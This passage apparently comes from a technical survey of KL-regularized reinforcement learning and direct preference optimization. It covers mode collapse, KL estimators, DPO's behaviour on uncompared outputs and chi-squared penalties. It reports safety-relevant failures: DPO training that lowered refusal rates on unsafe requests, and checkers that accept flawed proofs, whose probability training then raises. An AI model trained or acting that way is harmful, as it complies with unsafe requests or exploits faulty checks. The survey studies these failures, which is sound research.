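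Dymetman attributes the collapse to the family gap, which explains the fall from nine sequences to three but not the later fall from three to one. Suppose a bigram model sometimes writes 020 and sometimes 121. Its last token depends only on the middle one, so it must also sometimes write 021, which is wrong. A bigram model that is always correct can therefore use only one outer token with each middle token, and it produces at most three different sequences. A bigram model with near-perfect accuracy has to lose this variety whichever divergence the developer chooses.

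However, the final collapse is an optimization gap, because the family contains better models than the one training produced. Some come as close as we like to spreading their mass over 000, 111 and 222 in the base model's proportions. Such a model is practically always correct. It is also closer to the base model than one that always writes 000, because the divergence of an always-correct model with the base model's proportions is minus the logarithm of the base probability it covers, and covering all three strings makes this smaller. It therefore has the higher score at every $\beta$ small enough to produce the collapse. Dymetman's figures imply that at $\beta=0.01$ its reverse KL to the target is about 0.4 nats lower than that of the trained model.

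Eight random base models gave a similar pattern. At $\beta=0.02$ the trained models were correct 99.6% of the time on average, with a mean entropy of 0.23 nats. As $\beta$ falls from large values, total variation first improves because wrong answers disappear, which can hide the early loss of variety. The forward KL from the filtered model gets worse throughout.

### Collapse in a family that contains the target

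Dymetman also removed the restriction, so that the last token could depend on both earlier ones and the family included the target. Exact gradient ascent from the base model still collapsed at small $\beta$, because the steep gain from accuracy early in training pushed the model towards a single sequence before it got near the target. Starting from a solution for a moderate $\beta$ greatly reduced the collapse, so the outcome depended on the path training took.

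A simpler case shows how a path can destroy the odds. Give each output $x$ its own adjustable score $\theta_x$, with probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta_x}$. The gradient of the penalized objective is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta_x}=q(x)\left[r(x)-\beta\log\frac{q(x)}{p_0(x)}-J\right].$$

Because of the factor $q(x)$, training moves common outputs faster than rare ones. With no penalty, the log-odds between two correct outputs change at the rate $(1-J)(q_1-q_2)$, so the odds shift further toward the more common one until the model is always right. In the three-output example with $\beta=0$, the odds between b and c start at 39 to 1 and reach about 1,500 to 1 by the time the model earns the reward 99.9% of the time. A small $\beta$ would eventually restore the original odds, but the penalty's pull on c is proportional to $\beta$ and c's probability, which is by then below one in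 a thousand.

Reward maximization alone does not have this effect. Multiplying every probability by $e^{\eta r(x)}$ and then normalizing preserves the odds between equally rewarded outputs. After $n$ steps, this update gives exactly the target posterior for $\beta=1/(n\eta)$. The loss of variety in the example comes from combining equal rewards for b and c with a gradient that favours common outputs.

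*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the loss of variety to the expected-return objective and argues that a KL penalty only counteracts the collapse without removing its cause. Its remedy divides each reward by the outcome's current probability, which cancels the advantage of common outcomes. Training then favours outcomes in proportion to their rewards, so equally rewarded outcomes become equally likely. This restores variety but not the base model's probabilities.

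### When the target itself is concentrated

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that perfect optimization would often give little variety too. For any two outputs, the target satisfies

$$\log\frac{p^*(x_1)}{p^*(x_2)}=\log\frac{p_0(x_1)}{p_0(x_2)}+\frac{r(x_1)-r(x_2)}{\beta}.$$

If two outputs are equally likely under the base model and their rewards differ by 0.1, the exact posterior at $\beta=0.001$, which the researchers call a commonly used value, makes the higher-reward output about $2.7\times10^{43}$ times as likely as the other. Reward models that score text on a continuous scale rarely give ties, so a tiny and possibly meaningless difference in score can eliminate an answer.

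When both the rewards and the base probabilities differ, $\beta$ determines which output is more likely under the target distribution. In one of the paper's examples, two good outputs have rewards of 0.75 and 1 and base probabilities of about 1.7% and 0.26%, respectively. The target favours the output with the higher base probability when $\beta$ is above 0.132 and the one with the higher reward when $\beta$ is below it. In the paper's simulations, the switch occurred between 0.15 and 0.10, as the formula predicts.

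When two outputs have equal rewards, the formula recovers the guarantee that their odds do not change. GX-Chen and colleagues consider this a defect. They call a target multimodal only if every high-reward output has a high probability, so a target that keeps the odds of b to c at 39 to 1 does not qualify. Lowering $\beta$ does not raise c's probability relative to b's, because $\beta$ cancels from the ratio.

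The paper's remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the rewards. It picks a good output $z$ that is common under the base model and gives every output $x$ above a quality threshold the reward $r(z)+\beta\log(p_0(z)/p_0(x))$. The log term exactly offsets the lower base probability of $x$. In the three-output example with $\beta=1$, the reward for c rises from 1 to 4.66, and the target becomes 22% a, 39% b and 39% c. The 2026 version of the paper reports that MARA increased variety without reducing quality in language models and in a model that designs molecules.

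By design, this remedy removes the cap on how much more likely a rare output can become. If a checker wrongly accepts a flawed proof that the base model writes once in a million answers, the ordinary target at $\beta=1$ makes the proof at most 2.72 times as likely. MARA's target makes it as likely as the most common accepted proof. The algorithm works on sampled batches, so the flawed proof gets no bonus until the model first writes it, but after that, training raises its probability.

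GX-Chen and colleagues also derive the target for a penalty based on the forward KL from the base model:

$$q(x)=\frac{\beta\,p_0(x)}{\Lambda-r(x)},$$

where $\Lambda$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Equal rewards still preserve the odds. Unequal rewards have a far milder effect than under the usual penalty. For two equally common outputs whose rewards differ by 0.1, the odds at $\beta=0.001$ are about 200 to 1 instead of $10^{43}$ to 1. As GX-Chen and colleagues note, GRPO may use a forward penalty by accident, so the astronomical ratio need not describe models trained with it. But 200 to 1 still leaves the lower-scoring output with only 0.5% of the mass.

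### Training with other divergences

Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, defend the target and blame the divergence. They take the filtered model as their target and train towards it with α-divergences, a family that runs from the forward KL at $\alpha=0$ to the reverse KL at $\alpha=1$. Each sampled answer gets a reward that depends on how far its probability is from the filtered model's probability, written here as $p_f$:

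$$\left(\frac{p_f(x)}{q(x)}\right)^{1-\alpha}-1.$$

A wrong answer always gets −1. A correct answer that the model produces as often as it should gets 0. If the model produces it 16 times too rarely, it gets 7 at $\alpha=0.25$ but only 0.003 at $\alpha=0.999$. If the model produces it 16 times too often, it gets −0.875 at $\alpha=0.25$, almost as low as a wrong answer. Near $\alpha=1$, all correct answers get practically the same value, so the method reduces to ordinary right-or-wrong training and no longer protects correct answers that the model produces too rarely.

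Kruszewski and colleagues limit this reward to 10, because rare answers would otherwise cause huge and unstable updates. At $\alpha=0.25$, an answer that is 1,000 times too rare therefore gets no more reward than one that is 25 times too rare. The model also has to produce an answer before the reward can apply. Each training run generated about 100,000 answers, so an answer with a probability of one in a million would probably never appear.

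The experiments used a 7-billion-parameter model to prove theorems in Lean, a language in which a program can check proofs, with about 10,000 problems for training and 200 others for testing. GRPO, with no KL penalty, had a much higher pass@1 than the base model, but the base model caught up by about 16 attempts. On one problem, the GRPO-trained model generated 16 identical proofs. Training at $\alpha=0.25$ gave the best pass@256 of all the methods and a clearly better pass@1 than the base model, though its pass@1 was lower than GRPO's. Values of $\alpha$ near 1 matched the accuracy of reinforcement learning and usually kept somewhat more coverage.

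GRPO with a strong KL penalty, at $\beta=0.1$, also avoided most of the loss. It made fewer problems easy than GRPO without the penalty, but only three problems became unsolvable, the same number as at $\alpha=0.25$ and many fewer than without the penalty. The unpenalized runs are not evidence that minimizing the reverse KL causes the loss, because at $\beta=0$ there is no target posterior and no reverse KL to minimize.

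The penalized run stopped far short of its target, the exact posterior. At $\beta=0.1$, a model that matched this posterior would solve any problem at least 80% of the time if the base model solves it at least once in 5,500 tries. Some of the shortfall may arise because the test problems were not used in training.

### How far the explanations conflict

Both sides agree on the formula but disagree partly about what variety means. Kruszewski and colleagues and Dymetman want the model to keep the base model's proportions among correct answers, while GX-Chen and colleagues want all good answers to be likely. A target that keeps b and c at 39 to 1 meets the first standard but not the second.

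When rewards differ, GX-Chen and colleagues have the stronger case, because the exact posterior itself discards answers that score slightly lower, and an optimizer that matches it more closely will discard them more completely. With right-or-wrong rewards, the exact posterior can't lower a model's pass@k below the base model's on the problems it trained on, so their explanation can't account for a model where this happens. The cause must then be the family, the optimizer, the gradient or a missing penalty.

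The remaining conflict is over how closely large language models can match the target, which is an empirical question. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that the direction of the KL matters little if the family is flexible enough to reach the target, and they treat large language models as flexible. Dymetman, and Kruszewski and colleagues, assume a substantial gap between the family and the target. No experiment here measures that gap in a large model. Dymetman's example with an unrestricted family shows that collapse can occur without any gap, so observing collapse does not prove that a gap exists.

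Kruszewski and colleagues propose testing this by starting training near the forward KL and gradually raising $\alpha$, but they leave the experiment for later work. If the final model has more variety than one trained at the high $\alpha$ throughout, the path of training matters. If the two end up alike, the loss of variety is more likely a property of the best model available in the family.

### Estimating the KL term

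Even a flexible family and unlimited training lead to the wrong place if the code follows the wrong gradient. The two common estimators of the KL term, which researchers call K1 and K3, are

$$\text{K1}=\log\frac{q}{p_0},\qquad \text{K3}=\frac{p_0}{q}-1-\log\frac{p_0}{q}.$$

Both estimators equal the exact KL divergence when averaged over the model's own samples. K3 usually varies less from sample to sample, so many programmers prefer it.

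An unbiased estimate can still give a biased gradient. Changing the model's parameters affects the average estimate by changing both the estimate for each text and how often the model writes that text. Putting the estimator in the loss captures only the first effect, and subtracting it from the reward captures only the second. Shah and colleagues explain that doing both gives the correct gradient for either estimator, up to a constant factor. For K1, subtracting it from the reward is enough, because the first effect averages to zero.

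The values in the table show why K3 fails badly when used in the reward. The code subtracts $\beta$ times the estimator from the reward, so positive values are penalties and negative values are bonuses.

| Model's probability compared with the base model's | K1 | K3 |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | −2.30 | 6.70 |
| Half | −0.69 | 0.31 |
| Equal | 0 | 0 |
| Double | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| Ten times | 2.30 | 1.40 |

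K1 gives a bonus to outputs that are less likely under the model than under the base model and a penalty to those that are more likely, so it pushes both back towards their base probabilities. K3 penalizes both, and it penalizes the less likely outputs more. An output at half its base probability therefore becomes even less likely, which increases its penalty and lowers its probability further. Shah and colleagues found complete or partial collapse in both models they trained this way, at every value of $\beta$ from 0.05 to 1. They suggest that the gradient's large bias and variance are responsible.

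GRPO places K3 in the loss. For outputs longer than one token, this applies the forward KL penalty to each next-token choice, at prefixes that the model generates during training. The penalty does not account for how an early token changes which prefixes the model reaches later, so training leads towards a different distribution from the target posterior over whole texts.

Shah and colleagues compared this placement with K1 in the reward by training Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems for 250 steps. At $\beta=0.05$, the unbiased version's scores were higher by a relative 6% on mathematics tests and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology. For a Llama model, the gain was larger in mathematics (16%) than in the sciences (4%). The choice of gradient therefore affected accuracy, but the tests did not measure which version better preserves the odds between correct answers.

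Sampling from an older copy of the model biases all four combinations. The standard correction multiplies each sample's contribution by the ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability under the older copy. This is unstable for whole texts because the token ratios multiply. If the ratio is 1.01 for each of 1,000 tokens, the text's weight is about 21,000. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies which weights each version of the KL term needs for an exact gradient. Weighting token by token is more manageable, but Shah and colleagues note that it corrects a token-level objective instead of the divergence between whole texts.

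A biased penalty can still be useful. When Shah and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on number puzzles with old samples, K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss both kept training stable at $\beta=0.005$, while training without a penalty was unstable. Neither version followed the exact gradient, so their stability is evidence that the penalty is useful in practice, but little evidence about whether the result is a posterior.

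### Recipes without a penalty

Some developers leave out the penalty. Dymetman cites two methods from 2025 whose designers considered it too conservative for long chains of reasoning, and Kruszewski and colleagues set $\beta=0$ by default in their experiments. With $\beta=0$, the formula for the target posterior divides by zero. If rewards are right-or-wrong, every distribution over correct answers is optimal, so optimality no longer implies anything about odds, rare outputs or the order of training stages. Which of these distributions the model approaches depends on the starting point, learning rate, stopping time and details of the update.

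Without a penalty, the base model can still influence the result because training starts from it. For the idealized update that multiplies probabilities by $e^{\eta r}$, stopping early is exactly equivalent to a KL penalty, so all the guarantees of the exact update hold again. Ordinary gradient steps have no such equivalence, as the odds of 1,500 to 1 showed. A safety argument about a model trained without a penalty therefore has to rest on an analysis of the update or on measurements of the trained model.

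Other recipes keep a penalty but change its strength or its reference model during training. RLHF Book describes a controller that can raise or lower $\beta$ by up to 2% at each update, enough to change it sevenfold in 100 updates. Some developers regularly replace the reference model with the current trained model, which Shah and colleagues mention as a way to close the performance gap between training with and without a penalty. If training reached the exact posterior before every replacement, ten rounds at $\beta=0.1$ would give the same result as one round at $\beta=0.01$. With rewards between 0 and 1, the maximum factor by which a rare output's probability could grow would rise from about 22,000 to about $10^{43}$, even though $\beta$ was still set to 0.1 in the code.

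## Direct preference optimization and the outputs nobody compared

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on a fixed set of human comparisons, using an ordinary classification loss. Unlike reinforcement learning, it doesn't need new samples at every step or a correct gradient for the KL term. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives the loss from the formula for the target posterior, so a perfect fit should produce the posterior itself. But the comparisons constrain the model only on the outputs that people compared.

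### Where the normalizing constant cancels

The derivation assumes that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model. In this model, someone comparing outputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ prefers $x_1$ with probability $\sigma(r(x_1)-r(x_2))$, where $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$. People therefore prefer the output with the higher reward 73% of the time when the rewards differ by 1, and 90% of the time when they differ by 2.2.

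RLHF fits a reward model to such choices and then trains the language model towards $p^*$. DPO combines the two stages. Taking the logarithm of the formula for $p^*$ and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x)=\beta\log\frac{p^*(x)}{p_0(x)}+\beta\log Z.$$

The intractable $Z$ is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels from the difference between two rewards:

$$r(x_1)-r(x_2)=\beta\log\frac{p^*(x_1)}{p_0(x_1)}-\beta\log\frac{p^*(x_2)}{p_0(x_2)}.$$

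Now replace the unknown $p^*$ with a trainable model $q$ and make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If $w$ won a comparison and $l$ lost it, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{q(w)}{p_0(w)}-\beta\log\frac{q(l)}{p_0(l)}\right).$$

The quantity $\beta\log(q/p_0)$ is the model's implicit reward. Each update pushes $\log q(w)$ up and $\log q(l)$ down, and pushes harder when the implicit rewards rank the pair wrongly.

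Rafailov and colleagues proved that an implicit reward can represent any reward function, up to a constant that changes neither the choices nor the posterior. A perfect fit should therefore give the same model as learning the reward and then exactly optimizing the KL-penalized objective, and that model would have all five guarantees of the exact update.

This equivalence requires that people choose as Bradley and Terry's formula describes, that there is enough data to determine their choice probabilities, that the model family contains $p^*$, and that training finds the best fit. It also requires coverage, which means that comparisons link every output the model can produce to every other, directly or through a chain. Drawing both answers in each pair from the reference model, as the original recipe does, provides coverage if the supply of comparisons is unlimited. Developers often prefer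 to reuse public datasets. If the model that wrote the answers is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first train a reference model on the preferred answers, which reduces the mismatch between the two models.

### One output without a verdict

Suppose there are three possible outputs, $\beta=1$, and people prefer output 1 to output 2 in 90% of comparisons. Nobody has judged output 3.

| Model | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Implicit reward of output 3, relative to output 1 |
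|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0 |
| First fit | 0.90 | 0.098 | 0.002 | −2.2 |
| Second fit | 0.886 | 0.096 | 0.018 | 0 |
| Third fit | 0.09 | 0.0098 | 0.9002 | +6.2 |

All three fits give output 1 a ratio $q/p_0$ nine times that of output 2, so they correctly predict the 90% preference for output 1 and have the same loss. But the third fit puts 90% of its probability on the output that nobody compared.

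The third fit is also an exact posterior, for a reward function that scores output 3 far above the others. The comparisons wouldn't determine a separate reward model's score for output 3 either, but a developer can limit the range of that model's scores. If all the scores lay within 2.2 of each other, exact conditioning could make output 3 at most nine times as likely as before, whereas the third fit makes it 90 times as likely.

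The two methods differ even more when the reference model gives an output zero probability. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and a dataset that contains one comparison, in which output 1 was preferred to output 2. The DPO loss is lowest when output 2 has probability zero, so a model with probabilities 0.1, 0 and 0.9 minimizes it. KL-penalized optimization can't produce that model, because $p^*$ is zero wherever $p_0$ is. The paper proves that the models reachable by reward learning and exact optimization form a strict subset of those that minimize the DPO loss. The example also shows that a flexible model trained on only one comparison per pair can keep lowering the loss by making the losing answer less likely, so a positive $\beta$ no longer keeps that answer's probability above zero.

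*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proved that DPO can fail without global coverage, even when the true rewards are bounded. The trained model can then have infinite reverse KL from the reference model.

These results show which models the loss allows, but training may not find the bad ones. If each output has its own adjustable score, gradient descent from the reference model raises output 1's score, lowers output 2's by the same amount and leaves output 3's unchanged. The final probabilities are 89.6%, 9.8% and 0.6%, which is harmless. In a neural network, however, outputs share parameters, so training on outputs 1 and 2 also changes output 3's score. In a test by Xu and colleagues with small networks, eight prompts and eight responses, DPO raised the probability of one response outside the comparisons from 0.11 to 0.23. PPO with a KL penalty kept such responses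 rare, although its reward model overrated some of them too.

### Preferred answers that become less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' log-ratios, so it can fall while both answers become less probable. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the preferred answer's probability and explain where the lost probability goes.

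A language model chooses its next token by comparing an internal vector for the context with a stored vector for each token. Suppose these vectors have one dimension, with "Yes" at 1, "No" at −1 and the more emphatic "Never" at −2. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the context vector in the direction of "No" minus "Never", which is +1, the direction of "Yes". If the probabilities start at 85% for "No", 10% for "Yes" and 5% for "Never", moving the context vector by 2 changes them to about 13%, 86% and 0.1%. The odds of "No" over "Never" rise from 17 to about 126, which lowers the loss, but "Yes" is now the most likely answer.

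Razin and colleagues observed this in real models, using prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. They first trained each model to give the preferred one-word answer, then ran DPO on a single prompt. They repeated this ten times for each pair of words, using different prompts, and averaged the largest drop in the preferred answer's probability during training. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" dropped from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of it went harmlessly to other spellings of "yes". Since each run used one prompt and one-token answers, neither conflicting examples nor long outputs can explain the effect.

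In a larger experiment, researchers trained models to refuse unsafe requests. For each request, they sampled two answers from the model itself, and a judge model marked each as a refusal or not. They preferred refusals to non-refusals and used a reward model to break ties. DPO instead lowered the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates fell by similar amounts on held-out requests. In more than 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals, so most of the training lowered the probability of one refusal relative to another.

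The researchers derived a score that measures how similar the model's internal vectors are for the two answers in a pair. Training on high-scoring pairs made the preferred answers less likely, while training on low-scoring pairs made them more likely. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised the refusal rate. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but the rate fell again when more pairs were kept. Adding a loss term that directly rewards the preferred answer also prevented the drop in refusals, but raised them less than filtering did.

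*DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that displacement also affects prompts outside the training set, with large falls in the probability of both chosen and rejected answers on test data. A fall alone does not prove that training has missed the posterior, because exact conditioning also lowers the probability of every output for which $\exp(r/\beta)$ is below $Z$. This can include a chosen answer that beat a bad rival but is still worse than average. Song and colleagues argue that the fall can be desirable when all the compared answers are mediocre and the model generalizes correctly to better ones. The refusal experiment doesn't fit this benign explanation, because any reward that favours refusals would have made them more likely under the exact posterior.

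In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated the part of each DPO update that raises the probability of preferred answers from the part that lowers the probability of rejected ones. They measured whether each part moved the model towards the answers it gave at the end of training. On new prompts from the training distribution, raising preferred answers accounted for most of this movement. On prompts from a related dataset, it did so only early in training. Later, lowering rejected answers moved the model towards its final answers, while raising preferred ones moved it away. DPO's effect on unfamiliar prompts may therefore depend heavily on which rejected answers developers choose.

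### Rejected answers as estimates of Z

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence*, offer a principled way to choose them. They define a probability model proportional to $\mu(x)\,e^{s(x)}$, where $s(x)=\beta\log(q(x)/p_0(x))$ is the implicit reward and $\mu$ is a distribution that supplies candidate answers. Fitting this model to preferred answers by maximum likelihood gives the loss $-s(w)+\log Z_\mu$, where $Z_\mu$ is the sum of $\mu(x)\,e^{s(x)}$ over all outputs. If we estimate $Z_\mu$ from the preferred answer and one candidate $l$, then up to a constant the loss becomes

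$$-s(w)+\log\left(e^{s(w)}+e^{s(l)}\right)=-\log\sigma(s(w)-s(l)).$$

This is the DPO loss, so the rejected answer acts as a one-sample estimate of a normalizing constant, much as the end point of a short Markov chain does in contrastive divergence.

Their method, MC-PO, uses this to pick rejected answers that make the estimate more accurate. It stores several candidates for each prompt and chooses one with probability proportional to $e^{s(x)}$ under the current model. This favours hard negatives, answers that the model overrates. The researchers trained a version of Llama-3.1-8B on prompts with ranked answers from several language models. Compared with DPO, which chose the rejected answer at random, MC-PO raised the win rate against GPT-4 from 33.7% to 35.8% on AlpacaEval 2 and from 60.3% to 63.8% on Arena-Hard, two tests of general helpfulness. Training took about 30% longer.

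Hard negatives might cause displacement because they can resemble the preferred answer. In another test, the researchers created a candidate by swapping two tokens of the preferred answer. Always using it as the rejected answer reduced DPO's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 to 1.1%. With the same candidate in the pool, choosing the rejected answer at random gave a win rate of 23.6%, and MC-PO gave 29.0%. MC-PO therefore handled near-copies better, but the researchers did not track the probability of preferred answers.

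MC-PO still has the bias of short chains. It runs a single step from the preferred answer and can only pick stored candidates. If output 3 is never among them, the estimate of the normalizing constant omits it, and no update corrects its probability directly. The gradient of the estimated $\log Z_\mu$ is provably unbiased if the preferred answer is drawn from the probability model, but the likelihood term needs preferred answers drawn from the target posterior. The same answer can meet both conditions only if the two distributions already match.

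An online version of MC-PO regularly generates new answers from the current model and labels the best of six as preferred. This is closer to the first condition, although the best of six is not an ordinary sample. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, online MC-PO scored 72.6% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 66.9% for the offline version. Online DPO with random negatives also scored 72.6%, so the gain on that test seems to come from fresh answers. The choice of negatives mattered on Arena-Hard, where online MC-PO scored 77.7% and online DPO scored 73.3%.

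The likelihood interpretation also changes the target unless $\beta=1$. If the candidates come from the base model and the preferred answers from $p^*$, a perfect fit makes $q$ proportional to $p_0\exp(r/\beta^2)$. At $\beta=0.1$, $q$ is the posterior for $\beta=0.01$. The win rates show that MC-PO produces more helpful answers, but they are not evidence that it comes closer to the posterior.

### How the choice of opponents moves the optimum

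If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly and every output has some chance of appearing, the choice of sampling distribution does not change DPO's optimum. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, show that it can do so for other preferences. They mainly study identity preference optimization (IPO), a variant of DPO whose optimum has a simple formula. With $\mu$ now the distribution that supplies the answers to compare,

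$$q(x)\propto p_0(x)\exp(u(x)/\beta),\qquad u(x)=\sum_{x'}\mu(x')\,P(x\text{ beats }x').$$

The reward of an answer is therefore its average win rate against sampled opponents. Suppose A beats both B and C 60% of the time, and B beats C 90% of the time. If all three are equally common as opponents, the average win rates (counting a tie against itself as half a win) are 56.7% for A and 60% for B, so training favours B even though A usually beats each of the others. If 80% of opponents are A and 10% each are B and C, the averages are 52% for A and 46% for B, so training favours A. DPO produces the same rankings, because at its optimum each answer's implicit reward makes its predicted average win rate equal its real one. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) derives the corresponding rule for a single update, which makes an answer more likely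 only if its true chance of winning exceeds the chance the model implies.

Chen, He and colleagues proved that no fixed sampling distribution guarantees that IPO will rank an answer first whenever it beats every other answer. For any particular set of preferences with such an answer, some distribution works, but finding it requires knowing something about the preferences in advance.

Developers often repeat the process, using the trained model to generate answers for the next round and sometimes to update the reference. The researchers model this with two parameters. The first, $\lambda$, is the share of new answers that come from the current model $q_t$. The second, $\alpha$, controls the next reference, which is proportional to $q_t^{\alpha}\,p_0^{1-\alpha}$. The reference stays at $p_0$ when $\alpha=0$ and becomes the current model when $\alpha=1$.

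Preferences can form a cycle: A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If the winner of each pair is preferred 70% of the time and the original reference is uniform, IPO has a balanced solution that gives each answer probability one third. With $\lambda=1$ and a fixed reference, this solution is unstable when $\beta$ is below about 0.115, so each round overcorrects for the last and the favourite keeps changing. At $\beta=0.2$, small deviations shrink to zero with a fixed reference but not with $\alpha=0.9$.

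When preferences have a consistent order, the danger is concentration. If the opponents stay fixed, repeated rounds settle where

$$\log q(x)=\log p_0(x)+\frac{u(x)}{\beta(1-\alpha)}+\text{constant}.$$

With $\alpha=0.9$, a nominal $\beta$ of 0.1 eventually acts like 0.01. At $\alpha=1$ the process has no such limit, and the researchers proved that the top answer ends up with all the probability for a common class of strictly ordered preferences that includes Bradley–Terry. They report the same qualitative behaviour for DPO.

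To test the theory, the researchers used human ratings in the HelpSteer dataset to build preferences among four answers, which gave 118 cyclic cases and 4,924 consistently ordered ones. In simulations of up to 3,000 rounds, increasing $\alpha$ or $\lambda/\beta$ strengthened oscillation in the cyclic cases and lowered entropy in the ordered ones. The simulations applied the formula directly and trained no language models, so they leave out the errors of real optimization. The cycles also depend on how the researchers built the preferences, since they scored each pair on a randomly chosen quality, such as helpfulness or correctness.

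### Fresh samples without fresh labels

Fresh samples can also help without new human judgments. Song and colleagues propose hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), which applies the DPO loss to the stored comparisons and uses samples from the current model to penalize that model's reverse KL divergence from the reference. In the three-output example, this divergence is 3.86 nats for the third fit and 0.37 for the first. Among all models that fit the comparison perfectly, the one with the smallest divergence gives output 3 a probability of 1.4%.

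Controlling the KL from the reference model weakens the coverage condition. DPO's guarantee requires that no model in the family make any output more than $C$ times as likely as the reference model does, for some fixed $C$. When the KL is controlled, this bound only has to hold for models within a given KL of the reference. That is still a substantial assumption, because a model with a small KL can make a rare output far more likely than the reference does. In experiments on summarization, HyPO achieved a higher win rate and a lower KL than DPO.

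The method has to generate text throughout training, which DPO was designed to avoid, and it again depends on a correct gradient for the KL term. Fresh samples also won't correct an output too rare to appear among them. Drawing the comparisons from the model before training doesn't prevent displacement either, since Razin and colleagues did this in the refusal experiment and displacement still occurred.

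### What a chi-squared penalty restores

Huang and colleagues instead change one line of DPO to get χPO, which replaces $\log(q/p_0)$ in the loss with $\phi(q/p_0)$, where $\phi(z)=z+\log z$, and clips very large gaps. This corresponds to adding a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty. The third fit's probabilities imply a reward gap between outputs 3 and 2 of 8.4 under DPO and 98 under χPO, so with χPO even a loose limit on the range of rewards rules that fit out.

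The new target has a much lower cap on rare outputs. At the optimum, $\beta\phi(q/p_0)$ equals the reward plus a constant. Some output must have $q/p_0\le1$, and there $\phi\le1$. If rewards span a range $R$, then $\phi\le1+R/\beta$ for every output, and so

$$\frac{q(x)}{p_0(x)}\le1+\frac{R}{\beta}.$$

With $R=1$ and $\beta=0.05$, a one-in-a-billion disastrous output can become at most 21 times as likely, whereas the ordinary posterior allows a factor of 485 million. Outputs with equal reward still keep the same odds relative to each other. But the cap limits excellent rare answers as much as dangerous ones, and the target is no longer a Bayesian posterior. The order in which rewards are applied can also change the result. For two equally likely outputs and $\beta=1$, applying a reward gap of 1 and then one of 2 gives final odds of 5.01 to 1, while the reverse order gives 4.84 to 1.

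Huang and colleagues also proved that, with $n$ comparisons, χPO's expected reward falls short of any alternative model's by at most an amount proportional to $\sqrt{C/n}$, where $C$ is one plus the alternative's chi-squared divergence from the reference. The data therefore only need to cover the model we want to match. DPO's bound depends on the worst-covered model in the family. *SquareχPO* (2025) attributes the difference to the linear term in $\phi$, which makes training conservative about outputs the data do not cover.

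In one of their examples, a safe answer has a reference probability of one half, and a good answer and a bad answer each have a probability of one in 20,000. After 10,000 comparisons, there is a substantial chance that neither rare answer has appeared, so the fitted reward may rank the bad one highest. At $\beta=0.01$, DPO then puts practically all its probability on the bad answer, while χPO puts about 0.24% there. Raising $\beta$ to 0.1 would reduce DPO's probability of giving the bad answer to about 1.5%, but in a harder example, no choice of $\beta$ fixes the problem, and neither does adding a term that rewards preferred answers.

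They compared the methods by training a 1-billion-parameter model to summarize posts, with GPT-4o judging the summaries against a baseline. At the standard $\beta=0.05$ and one pass through the data, χPO won 56.5% of comparisons and DPO 55.8%, a difference within the noise. After four passes, χPO won 48.0% and DPO 38.0%. At $\beta=0.005$ and four passes, χPO won 51.6% and DPO 0.5%.

The performance bound assumes that the model family contains the new target, that implicit rewards stay within a known range, and that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. The bound grows exponentially with the range of rewards, and the best $\beta$ depends on quantities a developer does not know. Huang and colleagues proved that no algorithm can achieve such a guarantee for general preferences, which may be cyclic, from a fixed dataset that covers only the model the algorithm is trying to match.

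## Staying close to a model that imitates trusted people

χPO, like every KL penalty so far, limits how far training can move a model from its base model. Such a limit makes the result safe only if the base model is safe to begin with. One reason to expect this is that the base model imitates people. If trusted people would almost never do something, a policy (a rule for choosing actions, such as a language model choosing tokens) with a small reverse KL from them will rarely do it either. If they never do it, any finite KL rules it out. This reasoning is correct, but developers cannot compute people's own probabilities. They measure the distance to a model that predicts those people, and Cohen and colleagues showed that the argument can then fail even if the model learned by exact Bayesian inference.

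### Two small distances that do not add up

KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality, so two distributions can each be very close to a third but far from each other. Cohen and colleagues prove this with a coin example. Suppose trusted people never choose heads, while their imitator chooses heads once in 1,000 times. The forward KL from the people to the imitator, which training on their behaviour minimizes, is only 0.001 nats. A policy that copies the imitator has zero KL divergence from it. Yet the reverse KL, from the policy to the people, is infinite because the policy sometimes chooses heads and the people never do.

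Rewards can make this much worse. Suppose heads earns a reward, the people never choose it, and the imitator chooses it one time in 1,000. A policy kept within 0.1 nats of the imitator can choose heads up to 3.7% of the time, and one kept within 7 nats can choose it every time. Exact conditioning still guarantees that the probability of a rare output grows by no more than a known factor, but that factor multiplies the imitator's probability, which is already above zero.

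### What an open-minded imitator cannot rule out

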